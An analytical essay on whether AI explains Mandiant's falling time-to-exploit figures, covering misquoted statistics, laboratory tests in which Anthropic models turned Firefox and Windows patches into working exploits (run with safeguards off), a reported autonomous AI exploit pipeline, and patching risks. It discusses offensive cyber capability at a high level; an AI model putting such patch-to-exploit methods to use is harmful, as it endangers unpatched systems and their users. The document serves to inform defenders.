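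The clause supports a warning about "automated front-running of security patches", for which Withers cites a July 2024 social media post by Timothée Chauvin. The fear is that AI could work out a flaw from its patch and attack before most users had installed the update. Defenders would then have to patch automatically and in real time, and a bad patch could bring down every machine that received it. Withers's example is the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a faulty update to that company's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. (The update wasn't a fix for a vulnerability, but it shows what can go wrong when a vendor changes that many machines at once.)

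The warning is a small part of a longer argument. Withers thinks attackers have always had a structural advantage because they need only one way in. Withers also thinks that, up to 2025, AI had on balance helped defenders by letting them monitor huge networks and respond at machine speed. That could change if the best AI became too expensive to run across everything a defender must protect, or if AI could carry out whole attacks without people. It could also change because AI is unreliable, which hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker can usually try again after a tool fails, but a faulty defensive tool may shut down the defender's own business. The passage on patches is part of this last point.

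Withers says the report gives more space to the ways attackers might gain an advantage because such a shift would be so destabilizing, "not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger."

*Tipping the Scales* warns about what AI might do later, so its warning depends little on Mandiant's trend and would still apply if TTE had been flat since 2018. Saying that the fall in TTE is a sign that AI was already making attackers faster is a much stronger claim.

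### Does the fall point to AI?

The dates count against the idea that AI caused most of the fall in time to exploit. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the disclosure period for Mandiant's 2021–22 cohort ended. The average time to exploit for that cohort was already down to 32 days from 63, so more than half of the 58-day fall came before capable language models were in wide use.

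AI is unlikely to have caused the drop from 32 days to 5 in 2023, even though that was its first year of wide use, because its effects on hacking still appeared limited in late 2025. In September 2025, Withers described the practical effects of the most advanced AI on hacking as "largely incremental", and noted that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had seen no fundamentally new attack capabilities come from it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that attackers had become more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last quarter of 2025.

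The mechanism doesn't fit well either. Attackers can reverse-engineer a patch only after it is released, so this kind of speed-up mostly concerns n-days, which were a minority in every cohort Mandiant averaged.

Even for n-days, TTE includes both the time it takes to develop an exploit and any time when attackers could have used the flaw but didn't. Withers's sentence reads as if TTE were only the development time. Exploits for the FortiOS flaw CVE-2023-27997 were public for 88 days before the first attack in Mandiant's timeline, so an AI that could write one in an hour would have made no difference in that case.

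AI could also push the average up. If vendors used it to find and fix flaws before attackers knew of them, there would be fewer zero-days, and so fewer negative numbers in Mandiant's average. The average might then rise as defenders did better.

### Misquoted figures

Some accounts that blame AI get Mandiant's numbers wrong. Claw Times, a news site, cites *M-Trends 2026* for a fall in time-to-exploit from over 700 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025, and calls frontier AI models "a primary driver". Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days. The numbers look like Flashpoint's average, which fell from 745 days to 44. Claw Times supports its claim about AI with models' rising scores on a coding test between August 2024 and December 2025, but most of the fall in Mandiant's average came before August 2024.

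FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* attributes to the same Mandiant report a median of 10 hours between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first working exploit. That is a different measure from TTE, which is the mean time until an attack.

Both sites also state that attackers exploit 28.3% of disclosed vulnerabilities within 24 hours, which can't be right. January 2026 alone had 5,045 disclosures, so that rate would mean more than 1,400 newly exploited vulnerabilities in a month, but Google counted 141 in the first eight months of the year. The 28.3% is presumably the share of exploited vulnerabilities that were exploited within 24 hours.

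*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the best studies of the subject, but it may contain a less obvious error. It cites Mandiant's 2020 analysis as showing that 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. The percentages that Metrick and colleagues published in that analysis seem to imply that 16 were exploited within a month and about nine later.

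The matching 16 suggests that Xiao and colleagues reversed the figure. If they are right, only 36% of n-days in 2018–19 were exploited within a month, compared with 56% in 2023, and there is a considerably stronger case that attackers sped up well before AI could help them.

### From patch to exploit in the laboratory

Whatever explains the 2023 figure, AI can now do what Withers warned about, at least under test conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, which it had used to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

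Xiao and colleagues then tested how well several Claude models could turn patches into exploits, using 18 recent security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, which was already public, produced two, and two older models produced one each.

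Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Given 21 patches, Mythos Preview still produced eight exploits that each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them. It built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

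The cost of developing an exploit may matter more for the offense–defense balance than the speed. According to Xiao and colleagues, this work used to take scarce experts weeks, so only well-resourced attackers could do much of it. Many more attackers can afford it at $2,000 an exploit.

These tests covered only part of an attack, and the researchers ran them with the models' safeguards turned off. They tested the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows flaws were useful only to someone who already had an account on the machine. A real attacker must also choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in how capable they look, though an exploit counted only if it worked on the vulnerable version.

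The Firefox results suggest that reverse-engineering a patch can lead to zero-days as well as n-days. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its source code, so outsiders can see a fix before users receive it. The median wait for the patches in the test was 19 days. Mandiant could well count an attack during that wait as a zero-day because it would come before the update's release, even if the attacker learned of the flaw from the public fix.

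### In real attacks

Google's reports from 2026 show attackers starting to do the same thing. In May, Charrier and colleagues described AI models as "expert-level force multipliers" for attackers looking for flaws and developing exploits. In September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google had found one by November. The system turned new patches for popular web applications into exploits and launched them with no human involved. The same server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

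*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a single operation, labelled a "pilot" in a configuration file. Google also found that attackers' AI tools were noisy and so easier to catch, and that defenders had to sort through many AI-written exploits that did not work.

Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print management software as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organizations, and the monitoring firm GreyNoise believes that those attackers also relied on language models, Riley reported.

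Mandiant counts only the first attack on each flaw, so its measure would leave out nearly all of this. The campaign that reached hundreds of victims, probably with help from AI, would not change the figure.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more per month. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, that Google attributed the increase to rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, thought attackers might be finding it easier to use AI on patches than to look for new flaws.

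This is the best match so far for Withers's warning, but it is inferred from counts and doesn't include a number of days. It is also slightly at odds with Google's finding that exploited zero-days rose to 22 in August 2026, from an average of 8 a month in 2025. One month may not mean much, but the number of exploited zero-days was evidently not flat.

Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026, attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average, but AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The true share is probably higher, because an exploit may show no sign that AI helped write it. It would have to be several times higher, though, for AI to account for most attacks.

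### Faster patching and its costs

Defenders have also sped up, but they started from weeks or months. Mozilla recently moved its smaller Firefox updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organization's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of those computers and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues regard both as quick by industry standards. Industrial equipment and medical devices often have to wait for a fixed maintenance window, and some can hardly be patched.

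If attackers could routinely match the laboratory results and produce exploits within hours, cutting the patching delay from a month to a week would still leave systems exposed for nearly the whole week.

Security teams also have more patches to install. Greig reported that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. A team that handles the same number of patches each month would fall further behind even if attackers did not get faster.

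Patching in a hurry has its own risks. AI had helped to find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organizations rushed to patch them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported remarks on the results by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this had caused an outage at the US National Security Agency (NSA) in November 2026. The NSA said only that an internal network had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance".

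The NSA case resembles the problem Withers described, though nothing suggests that the agency had installed the patch automatically. It is also just one case. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages in the same weeks, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI was not involved.

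Defenders could also use AI to write and test patches. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. Fixing a bug is harder than exploiting one in any case, because a patch must remove the flaw without breaking anything that customers depend on.

### Where the balance may go

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favor attackers in the near term for a similar reason. AI can reduce the steps and time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit. Defense is harder to speed up because it involves checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining complicated systems. In the longer term, defenders could gain the advantage because they can see inside their own networks, which attackers usually can't, and could use AI to find and fix flaws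 continuously.

In May 2025, Andrew Lohn of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, had declined to say whether AI would favor attackers or defenders. Lohn collected arguments that one side or the other has the advantage in different areas of cyber operations and asked how AI would strengthen or weaken each. For example, AI makes the systems that need defending larger and more complex, but it may also reduce the number of network connections to monitor. Defenders can gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the tasks that overwhelm them and they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Lohn called that advantage "far from guaranteed".

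Anthropic is more hopeful about the long run. It gave Mythos Preview first to organizations that run critical infrastructure, through a program called Project Glasswing, aiming to give defenders "a durable advantage". In its April post on the model, Anthropic conceded that attackers might do better during the transition, according to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched at that point. As each patch is released, attackers will be able to use it to locate the flaw on machines that have not installed it.

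Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can ever run out of flaws to fix. If AI could find nearly all the serious ones before a product went on sale, attackers would have little left to exploit, and how fast they could read a patch would hardly matter. Withers doubts that AI could do this, because complex software as people now write it contains an "effectively inexhaustible" number of vulnerabilities, so a more powerful tool will keep finding more.

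It is also unknown whether the strongest AI systems find every flaw that weaker ones do. If they do, a vendor with the best model can fix every flaw that an attacker with a weaker model would find. But if different models find different flaws, as human researchers do, that attacker can still find flaws the vendor missed.
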